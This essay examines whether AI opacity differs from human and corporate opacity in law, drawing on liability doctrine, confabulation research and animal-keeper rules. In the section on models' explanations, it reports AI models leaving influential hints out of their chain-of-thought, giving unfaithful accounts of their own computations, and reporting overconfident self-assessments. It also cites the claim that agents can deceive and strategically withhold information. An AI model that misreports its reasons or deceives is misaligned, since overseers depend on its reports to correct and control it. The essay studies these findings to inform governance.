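# Whether AI Opacity Differs from the Opacity of the Humans and Corporations Law Already Governs

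## The dispute, and how law deals with motives it cannot see

An agent is opaque when others cannot directly observe its real reasons for acting, and in some cases the agent cannot identify them either. The term comes up often in debates over artificial intelligence because the engineers who build the most capable AI systems cannot reliably say why a system did one thing rather than another. People and corporations are opaque too. Jurors cannot directly observe a defendant's motives, and a corporation has no single mind to examine. Courts and legislatures have still governed both for centuries. The dispute is over how far that experience applies to AI, whose opacity may be the same problem or one that the old methods do not fit.

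The AI systems in this dispute are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Nobody picks the numbers by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on vast amounts of text, measures how far its output is from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Later rounds of training do much the same with ratings of whole answers or finished tasks. Companies largely use these later rounds to try to make the model honest, careful, or unwilling to help build a bomb.

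Training leaves the model with dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, including ones nobody tested. People can use a model's "values" to mean these dispositions without implying that the model feels anything. Once training ends, the company can copy the weights onto as many machines as it can afford. Each running copy is an instance, and a million instances may share identical weights.

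### The worry

A legislature that wants a say in what such a model values can pass a statute, but a statute regulates behavior, by forbidding an act, requiring a precaution or making someone pay for a harm. It must then be translated several times before it affects the model's weights. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes one of these translations in the European Union's AI Act, where requirements such as "fairness" and "human oversight" become technical standards, and engineers' judgment replaces political debate. A company then turns the standards into training data and ratings, and training turns those into weights.

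Anyone with access to a model can test how it behaves in the situations they thought of, but nobody can inspect everything it is disposed to do. If one model treats job applicants fairly in every setting and another does so only in settings that resemble the test, an inspector with a checklist would pass both. On this view, the legislature governs the models' test results but has no real authority over their values.

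Bathaee (2018) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that black-box AI poses a problem for legal tests of intent and causation, which depend on evidence of what people planned, knew or could have foreseen. Lawyers can cross-examine people and read their e-mails and memos. A black-box program, Bathaee argued, decides much as people do but cannot communicate its reasons. Its makers may also be unable to foresee its decisions, so those decisions reveal little about what the makers intended. Part of this argument is dated, because a chatbot in 2026 will give reasons for anything on request. Those reasons may not be the causes of what it did, but people are also worse than one might expect at reporting the causes of their own actions.

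### The continuity reply

The common answer, the continuity reply, is that law can govern opaque AI because it has always governed opaque people and companies. It starts from a point American judges routinely make to juries. Under the New Jersey Courts' model charge *State of Mind* (1993), the judge explains that purpose, knowledge and other conditions of the mind "cannot be seen", and that jurors can only infer them from conduct, words or acts. If courts had to observe a motive directly, they could never convict anyone, so judges and legislators worked out rules that need only evidence of conduct, or only a harm.

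The argument's next step is that these rules also work on agents with no single mind. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) emphasizes how many legal rules presuppose distinctively human characteristics, but it also notes the counterpoint that corporations and governments have had superhuman capabilities for centuries and that human law has had to deal with them. *Operational Agency* (2026) places corporate personhood in a long line of legal fictions going back to the Roman law of slavery. By 1909, the US Supreme Court had accepted that a corporation could commit a crime. The argument concludes that an AI model is one more agent whose reasons nobody can see, and that the existing rules can apply to the people and firms behind it.

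This reply answers the worry by shifting it from values to conduct. Its defenders can concede that a legislature does not directly control what a model values, and add that it never directly controlled what a citizen values either. Legislatures could instead influence conduct. How well they can do so depends on their tools, which differ from one another more than the slogan "law never reads minds" suggests.

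The theory behind the most important of these methods comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who later sat on the Supreme Court. Holmes held that legal standards are external, meaning that a court compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. His example was a man born so rash and clumsy that he keeps injuring his neighbors. Holmes granted that God might excuse him, but the neighbors are hurt as much as if he had been careless by choice, so courts still expect ordinary care from him. In a Massachusetts case that Holmes admired, a man raised a stick to part two fighting dogs and struck another man in the eye. Although he meant well, his liability depended on whether he had used the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

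Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that contracts work the same way. The parties are bound because they said the same thing, whether or not they meant the same thing. Suppose two people sign an agreement for a lecture that names no date. One thinks it means within a week, and the other thinks it means whenever the lecturer is ready. A court will read it as "within a reasonable time" and hold them both to that, though neither had it in mind.

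Holmes advised anyone who wanted to understand law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man doesn't care about his neighbors' morals, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he studies what the courts will do as carefully as a good man does. This strongly supports the continuity reply, because it shows how rules can govern someone whose values are bad or unknown. But Holmes assumed that losing money and liberty matters to the bad man. Nobody has to check this for a human being, but it is an open question whether such losses matter to a piece of software.

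Inferring a mental state from conduct is different from applying the external standard, though the two are easy to confuse. Conduct was the whole test in the dogfight case, whereas here it is evidence of a mental state that must still be proved. Massachusetts judges tell jurors that it is "obviously impossible to look directly into a person's mind". Under the instruction, Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Knowledge* (2009), it may be reasonable to infer that a person knew about contraband lying in open view in a place they control. But the judge can also warn jurors that they must decide what this defendant knew, not what a reasonable person would have known.

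Other legal tools require no inquiry into state of mind. Under strict liability, a person pays for a harm without proof of fault. For example, someone who stores a large body of water on his land pays for the flood if it escapes, however careful he was. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when a delivery company compensates a pedestrian its driver ran over on the job. Regulators can also review outcomes. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where a drug can reach the market on the basis of clinical trials even though nobody knows quite how it works. Chesterman does not think this approach works everywhere. A court has to decide each individual case, and a good average over many cases does not justify a wrong judgment in one of them.

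### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) work out the reply for AI in some detail. They start from the fact that liability in criminal law, and in parts of copyright and free speech law, depends on the actor's intention or, more broadly, on mens rea, the mental state that many crimes require. They say that AI programs, or at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way humans do. If read literally, the old rules might then let people escape liability by having a program commit the act.

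Ayres and Balkin would close the gap with two devices that courts already use. The first is to ascribe an intention. Courts treat someone who acts knowing that injury is substantially certain to follow as if he had wanted the injury. Ayres and Balkin would likewise presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second device is the external standard, applied to the humans involved. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would be liable for failing to act reasonably. Where the law already holds humans to a stricter standard than reasonableness, that standard would remain. For example, a firm that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work, such as managing a client's money, would owe the client the highest care, just as it would if an employee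 did the job.

Ayres and Balkin treat AI as something that some people use and that affects other people, and they describe several ways to hold the users, rather than the program itself, liable. Whoever uses an AI agent is responsible for what it does on their behalf, as an employer is for a worker. Designers and trainers are liable for careless work under a test like the one for defective products, in which courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. A company that hosts a program for the public must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

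Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a chatbot to list the crimes of a named person who has committed none, and it produces a list, with dates. If the person is a public figure, American law requires proof of "actual malice", which means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. They think this test makes no sense for a language model. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate sources as a journalist should. A court would then consider whether the company chose its training text with reasonable care, built filters, tested the system, updated it as problems appeared and warned users. If a user publishes the list, ordinary defamation law applies to the user, who has intentions and ought to know that chatbots make things up.

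External tests are much easier to apply, but Ayres and Balkin argue that courts have demanded proof of a guilty mind because mental tests protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood the messages as threatening, because people who are unsure what the law allows will otherwise silence themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. This is the essay's most important argument, since it explains how the law could drop the mental test for AI and keep it for people. The argument is slightly incomplete, though, because the defendants would be companies and users, and a developer who fears lawsuits may well filter out true statements along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin rely on the flexibility of a negligence standard to limit this effect.

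Their premise about intentions looks weaker than it did. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, rejects the older picture of a machine that simply responds to its programming, arguing that AI agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. But the proposal does not really need the premise, because courts also apply external standards to humans, who do have intentions.

Foreseeability is the harder problem. Negligence covers dangers that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Bathaee doubted that the makers of a black box could foresee much. He rejected strict liability as a remedy for the same reason. It is meant to make people take precautions or limit their financial risk, and they can do neither if they have no idea what the system will do. His argument seems right about particular outputs but mostly wrong about kinds of harm. An AI company cannot predict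 whom its chatbot will falsely accuse of a crime, but it knows that chatbots invent facts, and it can filter, monitor and insure on that basis. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that using a system may itself be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability may lead to danger. Bathaee's objection remains strong for kinds of harm nobody has seen before, which presumably become more likely as AI agents take on more varied work.

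Bathaee's remedy is similar to Ayres and Balkin's. When a program only assists a human decision, he would largely keep the existing tests of intent. When it acts autonomously, he would make liability depend on how transparent it was, what constraints its makers or users had placed on it, and how closely they monitored it, all of which are facts about human conduct.

California has written part of the continuity reply into its statutes. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the reasoning is that if computers make decisions but cannot be accountable for them, accountability shifts to whoever built, modified or deployed them. The section removes a defense but does not itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute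 causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault.

Most of the difficulty may lie in how many people contribute to an AI-related harm. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that words like "autonomous" and "unexplainable" mislead tort lawyers, whose main challenge is that the harm's causes run through the conduct of so many people. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, also stresses that humans shape every step of an AI product, from selecting the data to tuning the result, but finds very few legal remedies when the product is unsafe.

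### Where courts do ask about motive

A driver who kills a pedestrian on purpose commits murder, while one who does so recklessly has usually committed manslaughter. In much of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for poor work or for no reason at all, but not because of the worker's race, so two dismissals can look identical from outside even though only one is illegal. Fraud typically requires that the speaker knew a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was, and meant someone to rely on it. Bathaee adds market manipulation, which can depend on whether a trader acted in order to move the price.

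The external standard does not help in these areas, so the continuity reply has to rely on inference. Inference requires both evidence and background knowledge of how that evidence relates to minds. In Bathaee's example, courts may treat a defendant's intimidation of a witness as a sign that he knows he is guilty. Jurors can follow that reasoning because they are human and have known other humans all their lives. No juror has a comparable sense of what a language model's behavior indicates, and even specialists have had only a few years to develop one.

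Ayres and Balkin would avoid the difficulty by asking instead whether the designers took enough care. That works well enough for compensation, but a legal system that used this approach everywhere would lose some of the distinctions people care about most, such as the one between carelessness and murder or fraud.

### Secrecy, complexity and natural opacity

How hard it is to find evidence of a reason depends on why the reason is hidden. Chesterman distinguishes three sources of opacity and thinks only one is new to law.

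Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge who sentenced him to six years cited a score from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company behind it regarded the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had produced the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but, as Chesterman reports in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, required that any future use of the software come with a written notice about its secrecy and limited accuracy. Courts can order such secrets disclosed. Other systems are opaque because they are complex. Many people may have added to them over the years, until only specialists can follow them. Courts have long dealt with that by calling experts.

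Natural opacity, as Chesterman calls it, is different because there may be no explanation for the owner to hand over or the expert to give. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at the board game Go, and its programmers could not explain how it had come up with its strategies. Chesterman sees three options for systems like this, which are to invent new forms of explanation, to accept that some decisions have none, or to keep machines from making certain decisions.

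A leading language model usually combines all of these, so its maker can blame the wrong one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that technical inscrutability is overstated and that much opacity is deliberate. They say developers choose how opaque a system will be, and a more explainable system often performs only slightly worse. Even an inscrutable system has training data, objectives and error rates that its maker could disclose. Under their proposal, if a system makes many more mistakes about one social group than another, its operator would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

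For a program that scores loan applicants, this may give a regulator most of what it needs. But an error rate summarizes only past cases, and the worry about values also concerns a model's disposition, which includes what it would do in cases that have not happened.

### What the comparison depends on

Whether an AI system resembles the opaque agents courts already handle should therefore be settled case by case, and the answer depends on a few questions.

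1. Can anyone find out the reason? With people, investigators have testimony, documents and a lifetime's knowledge of human nature. With a model they have the records of what it did, and they can also run the same weights again under altered conditions, which nobody can do with a defendant.

2. Does a sanction reach the agent? *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that human agents who misbehave face fines and even criminal penalties, and software agents do not. *How to Count AIs* (2026) maintains that AI agents can respond to incentives all the same. If they cannot, a penalty has to work through the company, and the company has to know how to change the model.

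3. Do the agents fail together? A thousand human drivers make different mistakes on different days. A thousand instances with the same weights may all make the same mistake when they meet the same situation, which is an extreme form of what statisticians call correlated error.

4. Does the agent stay the same? Employers and licensing boards trust people on their track record, the evidence of reliability in their past conduct. A developer can replace a model's weights overnight, and the record then belongs to a system that is no longer running.

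5. Is there anyone to sanction? Courts need a responsibility-bearer, an identifiable person or body that they can question, penalize or order to stop. Ayres and Balkin's proposal needs one every time, because it works entirely through the people behind the program.

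## People who misreport their own reasons, and models that do the same

Psychologists have known for half a century that people can sincerely give a reason for an act that was not its cause, which they call confabulation. The finding appeals to defenders of the continuity reply because, if people cannot reliably explain themselves either, a model's unreliable explanations seem to be no special obstacle to governing it. Whether that follows depends on how people's explanations go wrong and whether models' explanations go wrong in the same way.

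### Stockings, detergent and a novel

The classic evidence that people misreport their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

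In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average rate of the answers they suggested, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

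Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by theorizing about what would plausibly cause the behavior, rather than by remembering what did. The best support came from a study in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said that it had made the scene more powerful. Students who had not read the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers seem to have known no more about their own reactions than outsiders could guess.

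This is awkward for courts, which let jurors infer motives from their general knowledge of people. If a witness explains her actions with the same folk theory the jurors hold, they will find her convincing whether or not she is right.

The studies do not show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson warned that they had picked situations where they expected errors, though they admitted that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They expected people to be accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, which presumably covers much of daily life. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics who cite the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is for. That seems fair up to a point, since a shopper may know that the last pair looked best to her without knowing what made it look best.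 But a court that asks about motive often wants to know what caused the preference.

### Defending a face one did not choose

The stocking study also cannot show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, because some people would have chosen the pair on the right wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect individual errors. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

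People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they reported in interviews afterward brought the figure to no more than 26%. In most of the other trials they explained the choice they had not made, and raters who did not know which explanations were which found these as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave a reason that fit only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

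The stray smile suggests that some trace of the real decision survives. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, looked for that trace with a brain-computer interface. Thirty people watched an overlaid face and spiral and chose which to concentrate on, while a computer estimated their choice from their brains' electrical activity. The screen then displayed the object the computer had picked, except in a quarter of the trials, when it deliberately displayed the other one. People then reported their choice and how sure they were of it.

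Their reports matched the computer's estimate 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback, where guessing would give 50%. The more clearly the brain signal had favored one object, the more often people reported that object, even when the screen contradicted them. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine real evidence of their decision with outside cues, and rely on the cues when the evidence is weak. After false feedback, people were right 66% of the time when they felt unsure but only 46% of the time when they felt sure. These figures are rough because the computer was right only about 78% of the time in practice trials with known answers. The experiment also tested whether people knew what they had chosen, which is presumably easier than knowing why they chose it.

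Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people who seem blind to the swap notice it and say nothing. They had 64 people choose between pictures on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. With color photographs, people objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. Once the experimenters revealed the trick, people could identify most of the others, bringing the total to 92%. With black-and-white faces, the total was 72%. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swaps they had not objected to.

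Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment never objected. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight of the ten acknowledged giving reasons for the wrong picture anyway. That is closer to politeness than to confabulation. The result is less clear for faces, where people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Eight swaps also give a person more chances to become suspicious than three. Still, Grassi and colleagues' results make it hard to read the 2005 figures as a measure of how little people know about themselves.

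Cross-examination can sometimes expose a made-up reason when the witness knows it is made up, but it is much less effective when the witness believes it.

### Models that leave out the hint

Researchers test language models in much the same way. They change something in the input that affects the answer, then check whether the explanation includes it. The explanation is often a chain of thought, a series of steps the model writes before its answer. Many engineers treat it as a record of the model's reasoning.

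Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review the evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a poor record of how it reached its answer. An early experiment by Turpin and colleagues closely resembles the stocking study. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. On new questions, the models often picked that position even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning never mentioned position and instead justified whichever answer they had picked. Chen and colleagues later put a suggested answer in the question. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and today's are far more capable, so the percentages may well have changed. Barez and colleagues also cite other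 researchers' warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

In an arithmetic example from the same review, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with a separate calculation. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. People teach addition this way, and the training text must contain many examples of it. Nisbett and Wilson's account of people fits this case well, because the model gave a standard theory of how one adds numbers, which reveals little about how it computed this sum.

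Models' reports about their own condition can also change with the wording around them. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a data-entry task that was secretly impossible. At every step the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain", which did nothing for the task. After a model used the tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in every model. In two of the four, the first tool still lowered the rating when the model was explicitly told to ignore such language.

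The obvious reading is that the ratings follow the story in the prompt rather than the state of the task. Szeider allows that the wording may instead change some internal state that the model reports correctly, just as a patient who says they feel better after a sugar pill can be reporting correctly. On either reading, an engineer could not use the ratings to find out how the task was going.

A model's fluent admission of error is no better as evidence of good judgment. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 made 23% of the matches correctly, where guessing would give 33%, and reported an average confidence of 88%. Lee then revealed the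 correct matches and asked the models to explain their errors. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Its explanations were the most self-critical, but it was also the least accurate model. With only three texts and no human comparison group, the study cannot establish how common this is, but it does show that a model can diagnose an error well and still have poor judgment.

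### Evidence that models' self-reports can improve

Lee's study also suggests, however, that companies can train some kinds of self-report to be more accurate. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 25% of the time but reported 86% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the same company released about two years later, was right 63% of the time and reported 64% confidence. It also declined to guess in 15 sessions, sometimes on the ground that nobody can reliably tell a writer's age from an anonymous sample. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported only 67% confidence. It was the only model that reported higher confidence when it was correct, though the difference was very small. This is only partial evidence, because knowing how likely one is to be right is easier than knowing why one gave an answer.

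Researchers can also look inside a model without relying on its self-reports. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use two modified copies of a model. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original. In one test, the descriptions indicated that a model writing a couplet was planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions and applied the resulting change in the rebuilt snapshot to the model. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

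Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, report these successes but object to the standard used to judge descriptions during training. A description passes if it is informative enough to pick out the right snapshot, which it can do without being true. A host can find the right guest from the words "the tall banker" even if the guest is a dentist. The rhyme test shows that the edited state affects the next line, but Šekrst and Geld point out that such a test does not show whether the state is a belief, a plan or something else.

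Researchers put more trust in interventions, which don't rely on the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found what looked like an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had misread the representation, the swap would probably have failed. Testing each question this way takes a lot of work, but lawyers have no comparable test for a witness.

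### The double standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make the best-known argument about AI policy based on people's ignorance of their own reasons. They suspect that people demand too much transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how much they get from each other.

1. People are often mistaken about their own motives, and they hide the gap, even from themselves, by inventing reasons afterward.
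2. AI systems do little worse than people in this respect, and in some ways better.
3. When people justify an action to each other, they talk about beliefs, goals and reasons. Nobody asks for an account of the neurons.
4. A tool that supports or replaces this kind of practical reasoning should have to meet the same standard, and not a higher one.

They conclude that regulators should prefer explanations of an algorithm's reasons to explanations of its internal architecture, and that some proposed rules on explainable AI require too much. They borrow the idea of two levels from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he calls the intentional stance toward something means predicting what it will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires.

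The claim about people is well supported, although Grassi and colleagues' results suggest a more modest version of it. The comparison with AI is harder to assess. Psychologists and AI researchers both looked for situations that produce errors, so comparing the 13% of swaps that people noticed with the 25% of hints that Claude mentioned doesn't show which of them reports reasons more accurately. In a later paper, Zerilli proposed a better test, which is whether a machine's stated reasons predict its behavior at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. Researchers could run that test, but Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, knew of no study that had.

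The argument is weaker when it moves from how people justify themselves to what a tool should provide. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road. Zerilli and colleagues favor explanations like "It took a shadow for a pedestrian." That may be true, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether to replace a camera or retrain the model. When a technical fault causes the behavior, someone has to examine how the system works. Likewise, if a driver blacks out at the wheel, her reasons don't matter and the court wants to hear from a doctor. Software is more likely than people to fail in ways that can't be explained as reasoning.

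There may also be a moral reason to require less disclosure about people's reasoning than about software's. Searching someone's diary or scanning her brain is an intrusion, and a legal system might settle for her stated reasons partly out of respect for her privacy. A hiring program has no private life to protect, and any trade secrets its owner has are only a commercial interest. So even if people and software were equally opaque, it could be reasonable to require more disclosure about the software.

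### Whether people live up to their stated reasons

Peters disputes the comparison between people and models, arguing that a person who gives a reason both describes her mind and commits herself to acting on that reason in future. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on. Her explanation may have been false when she gave it, but it becomes more accurate as she acts on it.

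Some of the evidence comes from choice blindness experiments. In follow-up studies, people who had defended a face as their choice, when experimenters had actually swapped in the one they rejected, tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, experimenters misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and their attitudes could stay changed for a week, especially if they had given reasons for the rating.

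In the AI systems that Peters had in mind, by contrast, one program makes the decision and a second, which has no influence on the first, produces a simplified explanation of it. Suppose the first program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the second reports that the first used age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The report is false and will stay false until a programmer notices.

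The argument is good, but it proves less about today's models than it did about the systems of 2022. A language model writes its own explanations, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for its next step. A model that has just written that it weighs experience heavily may well do so for the rest of the conversation, but it can't carry that commitment into other conversations by itself. Each of Lee's sessions started from scratch, so nothing DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotypes in one could affect the next. The recruiter can remember her promise at work the next morning, whereas a model's promise normally carries over to other conversations only if the company stores it for later use or trains the model on it. This makes the company responsible for whether the model keeps the promise.

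Peters also argues that human intuition is often less troubling than it looks, because it can come from good training. A doctor may no longer be able to say why a case worries her, but her hunch may come from years in which she learned the reasons and others corrected her. Peters contrasts this with a program that finds correlations largely on its own. That contrast has weakened too, since companies now train models extensively on people's ratings of their answers. It is unclear whether this gives a model anything like the doctor's grounds for her hunch.

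The larger problem for the law is that self-regulation shapes people's later conduct, while trials usually examine what they have already done. If a worker claims that her employer fired her in March because of her race, it doesn't help her that the manager has applied the official reason consistently since April. It may even hurt her case, because the manager can now point to that record. A manager who is unaware of his bias can also keep to his stated reason while the bias decides every close case. Peters concedes that giving a reason does not change what caused the original decision. The argument shows that people can make themselves more predictable by explaining themselves, which helps anyone who deals with them later, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know why they acted as they did.

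### How much equal self-ignorance would prove

If people and models turned out to misreport their reasons equally often, that would defeat one argument against governing AI, that law cannot deal with an agent that gives unreliable accounts of itself. Courts deal with such agents every day, but largely by relying on external standards and other evidence. Facts about human introspection cannot show whether those methods work on a model. The continuity reply requires that they do, so it gets less support from Nisbett and Wilson than its defenders tend to assume.

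Even if models understood their own reasons no worse than people do, that would also be a poor reason to accept their explanations at face value. Many researchers already seem to accept them. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that about 22% relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model was really doing. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. These researchers could have learned more by changing the input and rerunning the model to see what affected its answer. A regulator who accepted a model's stated reasons because people's are no better would give up the ability to run such tests, which is the main advantage of dealing with software.

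However, investigators who rerun a model need a suspected influence to test. Turpin and colleagues knew that position mattered because they had arranged the answers themselves. Nisbett and Wilson were studying smell, and learned about position only because the stockings happened to lie in a row.

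## Dangerous animals, and what law assumes about human nature

A dog that bites a child cannot give even a mistaken account of its reasons. Courts have still decided claims over bites and gorings for centuries, so animals are the obvious precedent for governing an agent that is both opaque and nonhuman.

### How courts treat tigers and dogs

Under the common law, the judge-made law that the United States inherited from England, a claim over an animal attack runs roughly like this:

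1. The court classifies the animal. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, counts an animal as wild if people have not generally domesticated its kind and that kind is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

2. If the animal is wild, its owner pays for the physical harm it causes, however careful the owner was.

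3. If the animal is domestic, the owner pays without proof of fault only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and the harm came from that tendency.

4. If he had no reason to know, the victim has to prove negligence.

California judges tell jurors that keepers of wild animals are liable "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals" (Justia, *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal*, 2003). The law has traditionally been more lenient with dog owners. The South Carolina Bar (2019) explains that a careful owner is not liable when a formerly peaceable animal suddenly hurts someone. Many states have since passed stricter dog-bite statutes, but the older rule shows the reasoning more clearly.

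That reasoning substitutes knowledge of the species for knowledge of the individual. Nobody has to find out whether a particular tiger was gentler than most, because tigers are known to be dangerous. Long experience supports a presumption that dogs are harmless, and a dog's own history matters when it suggests otherwise. Strict liability extends only about as far as this knowledge. According to Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the injury must come from a dangerous tendency that is characteristic of such an animal or that the keeper has reason to know of, so someone who trips over a sleeping bear would presumably have to prove negligence.

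Judges also decide whether to treat a species as a single class or divide it further, such as by sex. Jay Rhodes sued the owner of a ram in Washington State, arguing that rams, as males, are dangerous enough to justify strict liability. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, Chief Judge Siddoway acknowledged that the Restatement's commentary had suggested courts might consider an animal's sex, but the court declined to do so. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh*, the court reasoned that negligence law already requires more care with more dangerous animals, and that farmers need males for breeding.

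The sanction always falls on the keeper. A tiger cannot pay damages or understand a judgment, but its keeper can build a stronger cage or stop keeping tigers. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes strict liability as resting on the premise that someone creates a danger and is able to control it.

Animals therefore support the continuity reply better than people's confabulations do, because courts govern animals without any evidence of their reasons. But the rule depends on the animal being of a familiar kind and having a keeper who can control it, and an AI agent may meet neither condition.

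Some lawyers would extend the rule to AI anyway. Anat Lior, a legal scholar interviewed in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, compares using AI to owning a tiger and favors strict liability, though she concedes this view is unpopular. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to treat the user as the agent's keeper. An agent might count as a dangerous species if, for example, it lacked safeguards. Krook worries that a user could escape liability because the agent had never done anything dangerous before. That is a problem only if courts treat the agent like a dog. The keeper of a tiger is liable even for its first attack, so if a legislature classed some agents as dangerous species, a user would be liable for the first harm such an agent caused.

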